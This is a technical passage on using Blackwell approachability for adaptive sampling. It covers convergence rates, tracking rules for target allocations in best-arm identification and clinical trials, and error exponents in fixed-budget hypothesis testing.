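*Approachability, fast and slow* (Perchet and Mannor, 2013) showed that the distance can shrink like 1/T in certain cases, depending on the geometry of the target and the game. The site example is one of these cases. Let E be the total of b − a over all rounds so far. If E is positive, the strategy plays a = 1, which lowers E by at most 1 or leaves it unchanged. If E is negative, it plays a = 0, which raises E by at most 1 or leaves it unchanged. So E stays between −1 and 1, and the distance after t rounds is at most 0.707/t. After 100 rounds this bound is 0.007, twenty times smaller than the general bound.

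Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, proved that under Blackwell's strategy the average approaches a target with a smooth boundary at a rate of log T/T. As the average settles, the direction to a smooth target turns by only about 1/t in round t. Near a corner, a small change in the average can turn the direction much more. Many practical targets have corners, including the quarter-plane of limits, so an experimenter should plan for a rate of 1/√T.

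### Plotting the distance

Plotting dₜ against √t is a useful check on a run. The guarantee is the curve M/√t, which halves each time √t doubles (four times as many rounds). If the target is approachable and the experimenter carries out every step exactly, no point can lie above this curve, whatever the data. A point above it means there is an error, such as a payoff outside the assumed range. Points below the curve are much weaker evidence that the run is correct, because the data are seldom as unfavourable as possible.

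The experimenter can make the check stricter by simulating the experiment beforehand with an unfavourable nature, which responds to each allocation with the v that maximises ⟨uₜ, f(w, v)⟩. For the unreachable goal a ≥ 2b, this nature chooses b = 1 in every round. The strategy sets a = 1 in response, and from the second round the distance levels off towards 0.447. A distance that levels off above zero indicates a lasting fault, and the first one to rule out is an unreachable target.

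### Exact shares or random draws

If each arm gets exactly its share of a batch, the bound M/√T holds for every sequence. The alternative is to draw an arm at random for each sample, with the shares as probabilities. This is usual when a round has only one sample.

Random draws add noise but do not change the rate. The difference between a drawn payoff and f(w, v) has mean zero in each round, and Shimkin notes that its average over T rounds is of order 1/√T. With N samples in total, the standard deviation of the drawing error in an arm's overall share is at most 0.5/√N, or 0.014 for 1,200 samples. If those samples come in 12 batches, this error is small compared with the site example's bound of 0.41. If each sample is its own round, the bound falls to 0.041 and the noise matters more.

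For random draws and convex targets, Perchet proved that the chance of the distance exceeding 2L/√m by η or more in at least one round m ≥ n is at most 4 exp(−η²n/(32L²)). With L = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 18% for η = 0.1 and about 0.0015% for η = 0.2.

The guarantee also requires that nature choose its move before the draw. If nature could see which arm was drawn, it could put all the cases at the other site, as in the mismatch example with unsplit batches. The experimenter should normally update the average with the shares the arms actually received, because an average of the intended shares would hide chance imbalances that the strategy can correct in later rounds.

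Random draws make the plotted curve jitter, so repeated simulations with the same data give slightly different curves. The spread between these curves should roughly halve each time t quadruples. If it doesn't, the draws probably don't follow the intended probabilities.

### Rounding and the number of batches

Exact shares are often impossible. A batch of 10 samples doesn't divide equally among three arms, and if the third arm always gets the extra sample, shares of one third each become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose that rounding shifts each payoff by at most δ. The payoff may then miss the half-space of S by up to δ, but it stays in the corresponding half-space of the enlarged set S^δ. Since S and S^δ give the same direction, the earlier proof applies to S^δ, and

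d_T ≤ δ + M/√T.

So the curve can flatten at a height of up to δ. To tell whether rounding or an unreachable target is the cause, the experimenter can repeat the simulation with larger batches. Ten times as many samples per batch cuts the largest possible rounding error to a tenth but doesn't change the floor from an unreachable target. Giving the extra sample to each arm in turn removes most of the rounding error if the results are similar from one batch to the next.

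Larger batches loosen the bound, because it depends on the number of rounds and not on the number of samples. Halving the bound takes four times as many batches. Splitting 1,200 samples into 12 batches of 100 keeps the rounding error in each share below 1%, but the bound is 0.29M. With 120 batches of 10, the bound falls to 0.09M, but the rounding error can be close to 10%.

The recursion proved above bounds the final distance by a constant divided by √B, where B is the number of batches. Vijayan uses the same recursion but states a tighter bound, a constant divided by B, which the recursion doesn't support. With 100 batches, the distance is guaranteed to be at most a tenth of the constant, rather than a hundredth. The error still vanishes as B grows, but making it small may require many more batches than Vijayan's bound implies.

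The same effect explains the T^(−1/4) rate of the block method of Mannor and colleagues, which recomputes its response only about √T times in T rounds. If the experimenter plots the distance to the target after every sample, infrequent recalculation appears as long arcs with a bend at the start of each batch. The distance can grow for a whole batch before the next allocation corrects it.

### Steps that are hard to compute

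Principato and Stoltz note that the strategy is often impossible to compute efficiently, mainly because of the projection. Projecting onto simple targets is easy. For the quarter-plane of limits, for example, the experimenter replaces each loss above its limit with the limit. Projecting onto a target defined by linear inequalities requires solving a quadratic program, which standard software can do. For harder sets, Shimkin showed that a regret-minimising algorithm can supply the directions without a projection.

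The experimenter need not solve the scalar game in step 4 exactly either. If each round's allocation can violate the inequality by up to the same tolerance ε, Perchet's analysis of such errors implies that the distance may level off at about √ε. The experimenter can prevent this by shrinking the tolerance over time. If it is M²/(2t) in round t, where M is the diameter, the errors add at most another M² to each line of the recursion. The bound becomes √2·M/√T, so the curve may be up to 41% higher but still falls at the rate 1/√T.

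Occasional large errors also do limited damage. Lee and colleagues proved that if a solver fails or a site ignores its instructions in m rounds, the bound 2L/√T grows by a factor of √(1 + 2m), so four bad rounds triple it. On the plot, a bad round may appear as an upward jump in the distance, which then falls again.

Garber and Massalha consider a more serious problem, in which finding the best option is NP-hard, as when an experimenter must choose a round trip through a network of sampling locations. There may still be a fast approximate optimiser, which returns an option costing at most α times the minimum. Using it does not guarantee that the experimenter reaches the target scaled up by α. Suppose the experimenter controls the first payoff, which can be anything from 1 to 2, and the second is always 1. The target is the point (1, 1). An optimiser with α = 2 may return 2 every time, so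 the average payoff stays at (2, 1), which is at distance 1 from both the target and the scaled target, (2, 2).

But (2, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2) if both numbers are losses. Garber and Massalha therefore aim for the set of all points that are no worse in any coordinate than some point of the scaled target. They proved that if the original target is approachable and the payoffs are nonnegative, the experimenter can approach this larger set at the rate 1/√T. For example, if the limit on each loss is 1 and α = 1.5, the experimenter can guarantee limits of 1.5. If the search over nature's moves is also approximate and finds at least a fraction β of the maximum, the scaling factor is α/β.

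This guarantee is of no use for a target such as the diagonal, where a smaller number isn't necessarily better. The method can also take a lot of computing. With one approximate optimiser, the number of calls over T rounds is of order T², and with two it rises to order T³ for the experimenter's side. For 100 rounds, that means 10,000 or a million calls, up to a constant factor. An experimenter who uses this method should plot the distances to both the original target and the enlarged set. The first may level off above zero, but the second should keep falling like 1/√t.

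## Keeping sample shares on a desired allocation

In the simplest use of Blackwell's strategy, the experimenter already has a desired allocation w*, such as the Neyman allocation, and only wants the sample shares to match it. Choosing arms so that the shares follow a given or estimated allocation is called tracking.

### The arm with the largest deficit

Suppose we sample one of K arms in each round. The payoff is a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the sampled arm and a 0 for every other arm. After t rounds, the average payoff is the list of shares N(a)/t, where N(a) is the number of samples from arm a. The target set is the single point w*, the desired allocation. Nature does not affect the payoff, so the target is approachable.

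The projection is always w*, so the direction has the entries u(a) = N(a)/t − w*(a). Sampling arm a satisfies Blackwell's inequality if

u(a) ≤ w*(1)u(1) + … + w*(K)u(K).

The right side is a weighted average of the entries of u, so the smallest entry can't exceed it. The arm with the smallest u(a) therefore always works, and it is the exact solution of the scalar game. Multiplying u(a) by −t shows that this is the arm with the largest deficit,

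t·w*(a) − N(a).

The arm's quota is t·w*(a). The experimenter doesn't need to split the sample or draw an arm at random. Whole-batch choices failed in the earlier mismatch example because nature moved second, but nature has no move here.

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) uses the same rule to find the arm with the highest mean. Its version, D-tracking, also has a safeguard for arms that have been sampled too little. Garivier and Kaufmann arrived at the rule from a lower bound on the number of samples needed and don't cite Blackwell. The short calculation above connects the rule to Blackwell approachability.

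Here are ten samples for w* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The lowest-numbered arm wins ties.

| Sample | Deficits of arms 1, 2, 3 | Arm sampled | New counts | Distance from w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.616 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0, −0.4, 0.4 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.5, −0.1, −0.4 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0, 0.2, −0.2 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.141 |
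| 6 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0, −0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.112 |
| 8 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.6 | 1 | 4, 2, 2 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 0, 0.4, −0.4 | 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 0 |

All the deficits are zero again, so the same sequence of ten arms repeats. No count is ever more than 0.6 from its quota, and the distance after t samples is at most 0.79/t.

### Why the error falls like 1/t

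The general bound for this payoff set is √2/√t, or 0.14 after 100 samples. The actual distance is at most about 0.008 by then.

The quotas and the counts each sum to t, so the deficits sum to zero and the largest one is never negative. The rule therefore samples only arms at or below their quota. One sample can put such an arm at most 1 above its quota, and the surplus then shrinks until the arm is sampled again. Any arm's deficit equals the net surplus of the other K − 1 arms, so it is at most K − 1. Every share is thus within (K − 1)/t of its target.

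In the general proof, the squared total deviation can grow by M² in every round, because the cross term may be zero each time. In this problem, the experimenter alone determines the payoff, and the cross term becomes more negative as the deficits grow. Drawing each arm at random with probabilities w* also satisfies Blackwell's inequality on average, but the cross term then averages zero. After 100 draws, the first arm's share has a standard deviation of 0.05.

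Garivier and Kaufmann proved a similar bound for targets that change from round to round. The experimenter adds up each arm's targets so far, including the one for the next sample, and picks the arm whose count is furthest below its total. The counts stay within K − 1 of the totals, however the targets change. For a fixed target, this rule uses the quota (t + 1)·w*(a) instead of t·w*(a), which can change the order in which arms are sampled but not the bound.

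Deficits also help with the earlier rounding problem, in which batches of 10 samples don't divide equally among three arms. If the experimenter carries deficits over from batch to batch, each arm's count ends within 2 samples of its quota, no matter how many batches there are.

### When the target comes from the data

The best allocation usually depends on quantities that the experimenter doesn't know. For four arms with success rates of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4, Garivier and Kaufmann compute that the best shares for finding the top arm are 41.7%, 39.0%, 13.6% and 5.7%. The experimenter can estimate the rates and recompute the target after each sample.

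A bad early estimate can permanently stop an arm from being sampled. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.8, and the target is the Neyman allocation, which gives the second arm 44% of the samples. The experimenter starts with two samples from each arm. The first arm has one success and one failure, and the second has two successes, which happens 64% of the time for that arm. The second arm's estimated standard deviation is now zero, which makes its target share zero, so it gets no more samples and the estimate is never corrected.

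To detect this fault, the experimenter should plot each arm's count over time. An arm that is no longer being sampled appears as a flat line, and its estimate is still based on a few early results. The distance between the shares and the estimated target doesn't reveal the fault, because after 100 samples the shares are 98% and 2%, very close to the estimated target of 100% and 0%.

D-tracking uses forced exploration to keep any arm from being starved of samples. If any arm has fewer than √t − K/2 samples, D-tracking samples the least-sampled arm. Otherwise it samples the arm with the largest estimated deficit. In the example, the second arm gets the 11th sample and, if its successes continue, the 18th, 27th, 38th and 51st. Its first failure makes its estimated standard deviation positive and raises its quota to almost half of all samples so far, so the arm then gets several samples in a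 row. The plot shows these samples as slow steps followed by a steep climb, instead of a flat line.

With two arms, the forced minimum is about 9 samples out of 100 but only 99 out of 10,000, so it hardly affects the final shares. Garivier and Kaufmann report that forced steps are rarely useful but sometimes essential. If the second- and third-best arms are equally good, an experiment without forced steps may never end.

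Their other rule, C-tracking, follows the sum of all past targets. It first raises any small target share to a floor of about 1/(2√(K² + t)), which ensures some exploration. With two arms, the floor is 4.9% after 100 samples and 0.5% after 10,000. Both rules make the shares converge to the true w* with probability one if w* is unique. D-tracking applies the latest estimate to the whole experiment, so it makes up for earlier undersampling, while C-tracking keeps mistaken targets in its sum and only dilutes them. Garivier and Kaufmann found D-tracking slightly more efficient in practice.

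They also compared D-tracking with a racing method, which uses a similar stopping test but samples equally from all the arms not yet eliminated. With an allowed error probability of 10%, D-tracking needed 4,052 samples on average for the four arms above, and racing needed 4,516. For five arms with success rates of 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18, D-tracking needed 1,406 on average and racing needed 3,078.

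Recomputing the target after every sample can require a lot of computation. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2025), in *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits*, point to earlier work by Jedra and Proutiere showing that occasional updates can be enough for asymptotically optimal results.

### Randomised tracking in clinical trials

D-tracking makes the next treatment predictable, but trial designers usually want to randomise it. *On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* (Yagouti, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2026) defines a family of randomised rules with a parameter α between 0 and 1. If a treatment's share so far exceeds its estimated target share, the next patient receives it with probability at most α times that target share. The rules differ in how they divide the remaining probability.

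For example, suppose the estimated target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the first 20 patients were divided 14, 3 and 3. Treatment 1 is above its target share, treatment 2 is three patients short and treatment 3 is one short. With α = 0.4, the probabilities for the next patient are:

| Rule | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based: extra probability in proportion to each deficit | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
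| ERADE 2025: equal extra probability for each treatment below target | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Interpolated D-tracking: all extra probability to the largest deficit | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With α = 0, the last rule becomes D-tracking without forced exploration, and treatment 2 is certain.

Yagouti and colleagues proved that under every rule in the family, the shares converge to the true target with probability one. They assume that the target is a smooth function of the treatments' mean outcomes and that no possible estimate gives a treatment a target share of zero. Including a starting value in each estimate can ensure the second condition. In the earlier example, adding half a success and one observation to each arm's record changes the second arm's estimated success rate from 1 to 0.83 and its target share from zero to 43%.

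They also proved that the gap between the counts and their estimated quotas grows more slowly than √n over n patients. Error in estimating the target shifts the counts by order √n, so it accounts for almost all of their deviation from the target in a large trial. For common outcome distributions, the final shares have the lowest variance that any randomised procedure can achieve for that target.

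The paper doesn't cite Blackwell, and some rules in its family violate Blackwell's inequality. If the target is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the shares so far are (0.5, 0.31, 0.19), a rule in the family may send the next patient to treatment 3. The inequality requires the chosen treatment's share minus its target to be at most −0.116, but for treatment 3 the difference is −0.01. Interpolated D-tracking always satisfies the inequality on average when the target is fixed. The proof for the whole family instead resembles the surplus argument above. Since the last time a treatment was at or below its target share, its probability has been at most α times its target, so a large surplus can't last.

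Some targets give a treatment no patients in the long run. For these, Yagouti and colleagues add forced exploration, which sets a minimum number of patients per treatment that grows without limit but more slowly than √n. In their simulations, this minimum is n^(1/3) − K/2, or 8.5 for K = 3 treatments and n = 1,000 patients. They proved that every treatment then keeps receiving patients and the shares still converge.

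In simulated trials of 1,000 patients, the treatment with the middle success rate had a target share of zero. For success rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the distance-based rule gave that treatment 12.1% of the patients without forced exploration and 8.7% with it. Forced exploration is meant to sample neglected treatments, yet it reduced the unwanted share in all nine combinations of rules and success rates, probably because it corrects runs in which early results made the wrong treatment look like the middle one. Even so, between 5% and 14% of patients received a treatment whose target was zero.

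A target allocation can be tracked accurately and still be a poor choice. In simulated trials with four treatments and 200 patients, Yagouti and colleagues tested whether all the success rates were equal. Without forced exploration, for rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the test detected the difference in 78.5% of trials with equal groups and about 81.6% with the Neyman target. For rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, equal groups did slightly better. Another target, designed to maximize this test's power, did worse than equal groups in every case they tried. For rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the test detected the difference in 9.3% of trials with that target and 18.4% with equal groups.

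### Several best allocations

Sometimes more than one allocation is optimal. Suppose sensor 1 should supply half of the samples, and sensors 2 and 3 are identical, so they can divide the other half in any way. The optimal allocations form the line segment from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). An optimisation program returns only one of them, and small changes in the estimates can make its solution jump from one end of the segment to the other.

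D-tracking fails if the program alternates between the two ends. At the first end, sensors 1 and 2 have the same quota, so the next sample goes to whichever has the lower count. At the other end, the same happens with sensors 1 and 3. The samples then go to sensors 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each sensor ends up with a third of the samples, even though every target gave sensor 1 half. The shares stay about 0.20 from the nearest best allocation. Forced exploration doesn't help, because no sensor lacks samples.

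C-tracking works here because the counts follow the summed targets, and the average of the two ends, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), is also optimal. More generally, an average of points in a convex set stays in the set, so it doesn't matter which optimal points the program returns.

Blackwell's strategy can use the whole segment as its target set. From equal shares, the projection is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the direction is (−1/6, 1/12, 1/12). The inequality requires the chosen sensor's entry in the direction to be at most −1/24, so the next sample must go to sensor 1. D-tracking violates the inequality whenever it chooses either of the other two sensors from equal shares. The projection onto a fixed convex set never moves further than the average does, so it can't jump.

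### When an action only influences what is observed

*Pure Exploration Beyond Reward Feedback* (Shahverdikondori, Rezaeimoghadam and colleagues, 2025) studies experiments in which each action produces an intermediate observation, or context, before the final outcome. For example, a clinician chooses a diabetes treatment, measures blood sugar soon afterwards and later sees how well the treatment worked. If the outcome depends on the treatment only through the context, the strength of the evidence depends only on how often each context occurs, so the useful shares are those of the contexts rather than the arms.

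The experimenter can't choose a context directly. But if the probability of each context under each arm is known, every allocation gives a known mixture of contexts, and the possible mixtures form a convex set. The best context shares may not be unique. Shahverdikondori and colleagues proved that they also form a convex set, and proposed G-tracking to reach it:

1. Compute the context shares x observed so far.
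2. Use the current estimates to find one optimal list of context shares, w.
3. Draw a line from x through w and extend it to p, the last point on the line that some allocation can produce.
4. Draw the next arm at random from an allocation that produces p.

A linear program finds p and the allocation together. Contexts that have been too rare get probabilities above their target shares, and those that have been too common get probabilities below them.

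The paper doesn't cite Blackwell, but G-tracking satisfies Blackwell's inequality on average for the whole set of optimal shares. The hyperplane through the projection of x onto that set has x on one side and w on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. The line from x through w can't cross the hyperplane twice, so p, which lies on that line at or beyond w, can't be on the same side as x. This holds whichever optimal point the program returns. If each sensor in the previous example is its own context, G-tracking gives sensor 1 half of the probability every time, so the jumps do no harm.

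Shahverdikondori and colleagues proved that the observed context shares converge to the optimal set, and that the method needs the fewest possible samples in the limit of very small error probabilities. One of their experiments shows how different the best allocation can be when contexts are visible. Contexts 1, 2 and 3 have mean outcomes of 1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the arms produce them with these probabilities:

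| Arm | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.280 |

Telling arms 1 and 2 apart requires good estimates for contexts 2 and 3, which arm 3 produces far more often. Given the true means, the formula allocates every sample to arm 3, the worst arm. For an error probability of 1%, the lower bound is then about 1,000 samples. Without contexts, distinguishing two arms with the same gap and normally distributed outcomes of variance 1 would take about 140,000 samples.

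These savings depend on knowing the context probabilities. In another of their examples, one context is very rare under the two best arms. The coefficient in the lower bound is 8 if the probabilities are known and at least 1/(4ε) if they are unknown, where ε is the probability of the rare context under the best arm. For ε = 0.001, the coefficient with unknown probabilities is therefore at least 250.

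*Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs* (Russo, Song and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a related problem in which sampling one arm can also reveal the outcomes of others. If arm b reveals arm a's outcome with probability G(b, a), the allocation w yields observations of arm a at the rate w(1)G(1, a) + … + w(K)G(K, a). The paper shows that the evidence depends on these rates rather than directly on how often the experimenter chooses each arm. The experimenter may therefore have no reason to sample an arm that reveals nothing, even if it is the best one.

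## Writing a fixed-budget test as a target set

Tracking requires a target allocation, but in a hypothesis test the best allocation usually depends on which hypothesis is true, and the experimenter doesn't know that yet. Vijayan therefore sets a target for the evidence in the samples instead of for the sample shares.

### The test

The experimenter starts with a list of m hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Hypothesis i gives the full outcome distribution pᵢₐ of every arm a, so the only unknown is which hypothesis is true. The experimenter has a fixed budget of T samples, chooses the arms along the way, and must then name one hypothesis, even if the evidence is weak. Vijayan calls this active simple hypothesis testing and mentions choosing a communication channel and placing sensors as applications.

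Vijayan also assumes that each sample has finitely many possible outcomes and that every hypothesis gives each outcome a positive probability, so no single sample can rule out a hypothesis.

Here is an example with two hypotheses and two arms, where each sample is a success or a failure.

| Arm | Success rate under hypothesis 1 | Success rate under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

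Both arms help to tell the hypotheses apart, but a sample from B is worth much more than a sample from A.

### Divergence, Chernoff information and error exponents

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution p explains outcome frequencies q:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. If we write a success rate in place of the whole distribution, D(0.5‖0.8) is 0.223 and D(0.8‖0.5) is 0.193.

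If p is the true distribution, the probability that n samples show exactly the frequencies q is at most exp(−nD(q‖p)), and it falls at that exponential rate as n grows. For example, if hypothesis 1 is true, the probability that 100 samples from arm B include exactly 50 successes is at most exp(−22.3), or 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact probability is 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, about 12 times smaller, but this factor grows only like √n.

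The Chernoff information of two distributions p and q is

C(p, q) = max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 of −log Σ p(y)ˢ q(y)¹⁻ˢ.

The Chernoff information is also the divergence of a distribution midway between p and q from either of them. Data at the midpoint favour neither hypothesis, and they are the most probable data that can cause a mistake. The midpoint is a success rate of 0.5 for both arms, so the Chernoff information is D(0.5‖0.6) = 0.0204 for arm A and D(0.5‖0.8) = 0.2231 for arm B.

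When hypothesis i is true, the probability of a wrong answer falls roughly as exp(−RᵢT), where Rᵢ is the error exponent under i. Formally, Rᵢ is the lower limit of −log(error probability)/T as T grows. The worst-case exponent R is the smallest of R₁, …, Rₘ. In the example, exp(−RT) drops to one in a million after 62 samples from B or 677 from A.

Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, point out that an experimenter with prior probabilities for the hypotheses faces the same problem. The average error probability under any prior has the same best exponent as the worst-case error probability, because the prior only multiplies each error probability by a constant that doesn't depend on T.

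### Why the goal is a worst case

Even with only two hypotheses, no rule achieves the best possible exponent under both. Suppose all the samples come from arm B, and the experimenter names hypothesis 1 if more than half of them are successes. Both exponents are then 0.223. Lowering the cutoff to 40% raises the exponent under hypothesis 1 to D(0.4‖0.8) = 0.382 but reduces the exponent under hypothesis 2 to D(0.4‖0.2) = 0.105.

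Choosing the arms adaptively doesn't remove this trade-off. Hayashi (2008), in *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods*, proved that if the exponent under hypothesis 2 is at least r, the exponent under hypothesis 1 is at most

max over arms a of min over q with D(q‖p₂ₐ) ≤ r of D(q‖p₁ₐ).

This limit falls as r rises. Maximising the worst-case exponent selects the point where the two exponents are equal.

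A related question remained open for longer. It concerns best-arm identification, where the experimenter wants to find the arm with the highest mean, and the means can be any numbers in a range instead of entries in a short list. If the experimenter can keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough, Garivier and Kaufmann's method needs the fewest samples for every set of means, in the limit of very small error probabilities. *Open Problem* (Qin, 2022) asked whether anything similar is possible with a fixed budget.

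The natural benchmark is a static oracle, which knows the means and uses the best static allocation for them. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, showed that if one rule could achieve the best possible exponent for every set of means, that exponent would have to be the static oracle's. Degenne then proved that no rule matches the oracle everywhere in two cases:

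- two arms whose outcomes are successes or failures
- at least e^(80/3) arms, about 380 billion, whose outcomes have normal distributions with variance 1.

This did not cover any realistic number of normally distributed arms above two. Goldberger (2026) covered these cases in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, which applies to three or more arms with outcomes from any one-parameter natural exponential family, including success-or-failure outcomes and normal distributions with known variance. For every rule whose error probability goes to zero for all sets of means, there are means for which its error exponent is at most 85% of the static oracle's with three arms, and at most 55% with ten. The known exception is two normally distributed arms with known variances, for which the Neyman allocation is optimal whatever the means are.

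Goldberger's proof for three arms starts from data in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2 and arm 3 looks far worse. These data could be misleading, because arm 2 might really be much better than arm 1, or arm 3 might really be the best. The rule needs samples from arms 1 and 2 to guard against the first error and samples from arm 3 to guard against the second. If arms 1 and 2 together receive a share u of the samples, the rule gets at most u times the oracle's exponent in the first case and at most 5.83(1 − u) times it in the second. The best compromise is u = 0.854, where the two bounds are equal, which gives the 85% figure.

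In some tasks the shortfall is much larger. Degenne considers an experimenter who must decide whether all K components of a system perform above a threshold. An oracle that knows which component is below the threshold can spend the whole budget on it. The experimenter's best worst-case strategy is to sample all the components equally, which gives an exponent K times smaller than the oracle's.

A short pilot experiment can't replace the oracle's knowledge. Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, consider a pilot of √T samples. The probability that the pilot gives misleading estimates falls like exp(−c√T) for some constant c, which is far slower than exp(−RT). When the estimates are misleading, the experimenter allocates the rest of the budget for the wrong means, so the error exponent is no better than that allocation provides.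 Learning enough to improve the exponent takes a fixed fraction of the budget.

Despite these results, *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that a fixed-budget experiment needs more samples by at most logarithmic factors than one that can stop once it has enough evidence. But these factors matter when the aim is to get the exponent exactly right.

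As an alternative to the worst case, Goldberger suggests asking whether one rule beats another for every set of means. No rule beats equal sampling in this sense when there are two success-or-failure arms, but an elimination rule by Imbens and colleagues does when there are three or more normally distributed arms of equal variance. For a short list of hypotheses, though, the worst case has the advantage of giving a single number to maximise, and that number is positive whenever each pair of hypotheses differs on some arm. In best-arm identification the two best means can be arbitrarily close, so Komiyama and colleagues have to scale each exponent by a measure of difficulty before they take the worst case.

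### What a static allocation can achieve

With two hypotheses, the best worst-case exponent is the largest Chernoff information of any arm. Hayashi proved that adaptive choices can't improve on this, so putting every sample on that arm is optimal. In the example, that arm is B and the exponent is 0.2231. Hayashi contrasts this with estimating an unknown parameter, where adapting helps because the best choice of sample depends on the parameter's value.

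To see why adapting fails here, suppose the observed frequencies on every arm are that arm's midpoint frequencies. Each sample then counts equally against both hypotheses, by at most C, the largest Chernoff information of any arm. After T samples, data with these frequencies have probability at least roughly exp(−CT) under either hypothesis. Whichever hypothesis the experimenter names, the probability of error if the other is true is at least roughly exp(−CT).

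The same argument gives an upper limit for longer lists. Nature can pick any two hypotheses and play their midpoints, so the worst-case exponent can't exceed

R_upper = min over pairs i ≠ j of max over arms a of C(pᵢₐ, pⱼₐ).

With three or more hypotheses, a static allocation may fall short of this limit because the best arm for one pair may be useless for another. Nitinawarat and colleagues proved that the best static exponent is

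R_static = max over w of min over i ≠ j of max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 of −Σ w(a) log Σ pᵢₐ(y)ˢ pⱼₐ(y)¹⁻ˢ,

where the first sum runs over arms and the second over outcomes. The innermost maximum is the rate at which the allocation w separates hypotheses i and j. The minimum picks out the hardest pair, and the experimenter chooses w to make that pair as easy as possible.

Their example of the value of adapting has three sensors at three locations, with an event at exactly one of them. The experimenter can read one sensor at a time. The sensor at the event gives an alarm with probability 0.9, and each of the others with probability 0.1. For any pair of locations, only the sensors at those two locations help to tell them apart. The best static allocation reads all three sensors equally often, so two thirds of the samples bear on each pair. Its exponent is two thirds of 0.511, or 0.341.

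The adaptive rule always reads the sensor at the location that currently seems most likely, which helps compare that location with both of its rivals. The rule's exponent is at least 0.445, so the static allocation needs about 31% more samples for the same exponential error bound. The upper limit R_upper is 0.511.

For each location, the proof counts the readings that would be unusual if the event were there. An alarm from the leader's sensor adds one to both rivals' counts, and no alarm adds one to the leader's. If n samples include k alarms, the second-smallest count is at least (n + k − 1)/3. The final answer is the location with the smallest count, so it can be wrong only if the true location's count is at least the second-smallest, which requires many unusual readings. Vijayan's target set for general tests also uses the second-smallest of several numbers.

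### The optimal exponent and its cost

Komiyama and colleagues found the best worst-case exponent by considering rules that see the outcome frequencies of the whole experiment before dividing the samples. Let R₁ be the best worst-case exponent of such a rule. No rule without this advance information can have a better worst-case exponent than R₁.

They then reduced the advantage. The budget consists of B batches, and before dividing each batch the rule sees the frequencies in that batch and earlier ones, but not in later ones. The resulting limit, R_B, is never larger than R₁. As B grows, R_B approaches a number R_∞, and this is the optimal exponent. For any list of hypotheses, the benchmarks satisfy

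R_static ≤ R_∞ ≤ R_B ≤ R₁ ≤ R_upper.

Komiyama and colleagues conjectured that real rules might reach R₁. Vijayan disproved this for finite lists with a three-hypothesis example in which R₁ is 0.132 and R_∞ is 0.123.

To reach R_∞, the experimenter must know a batch's results before dividing it among the arms. Delayed optimal tracking, the method of Komiyama and colleagues, uses stored results from earlier samples instead. The experimenter first samples all the arms equally for K batches and stores the results. To divide a later batch, the experimenter computes the allocation from stored results, treating them as if they came from that batch. If the allocation assigns 30 samples to an arm, the experimenter uses up 30 stored results from that arm, takes 30 new samples and stores their results without looking at them. The delay requires K − 1 extra batches, which become negligible as B grows.

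Computing the allocation requires solving B nested optimisation problems, because each allocation must allow for everything that nature and the experimenter might do later. Komiyama and colleagues describe the method as almost infeasible to compute. They trained a neural network to approximate the allocation for a simpler rule based on R₁. The network's error probability came close to the theoretical limit in their experiments, but it has no guarantee.

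Vijayan replaced the nested problems with a partial differential equation whose solution gives R_∞. Solving it on a grid takes a number of steps proportional to KB^(m+1), which is practical for up to about four hypotheses. Vijayan also derived a rule from a second grid method and proved that its exponent can be as close to R_∞ as the experimenter likes. But the bound on the rule's computing time is proportional to KB^(m²+2m). With three hypotheses, the power of B is 15, so doubling the number of batches multiplies the bound by about 33,000. Vijayan therefore turned to Blackwell's strategy.

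### The test as a game

Vijayan's translation keeps the batches and turns the evidence against each hypothesis into one coordinate of the payoff:

1. Split the T samples into B equal batches. Before batch t, choose an allocation wₜ from the results so far.
2. After the batch, record the outcome frequencies qₜₐ for each arm a. These frequencies are nature's move.
3. For each hypothesis i, compute the payoff coordinate xₜ(i) = Σ wₜ(a) D(qₜₐ‖pᵢₐ), where the sum runs over the arms.
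4. After the last batch, average each coordinate over the batches and name the hypothesis with the smallest average.

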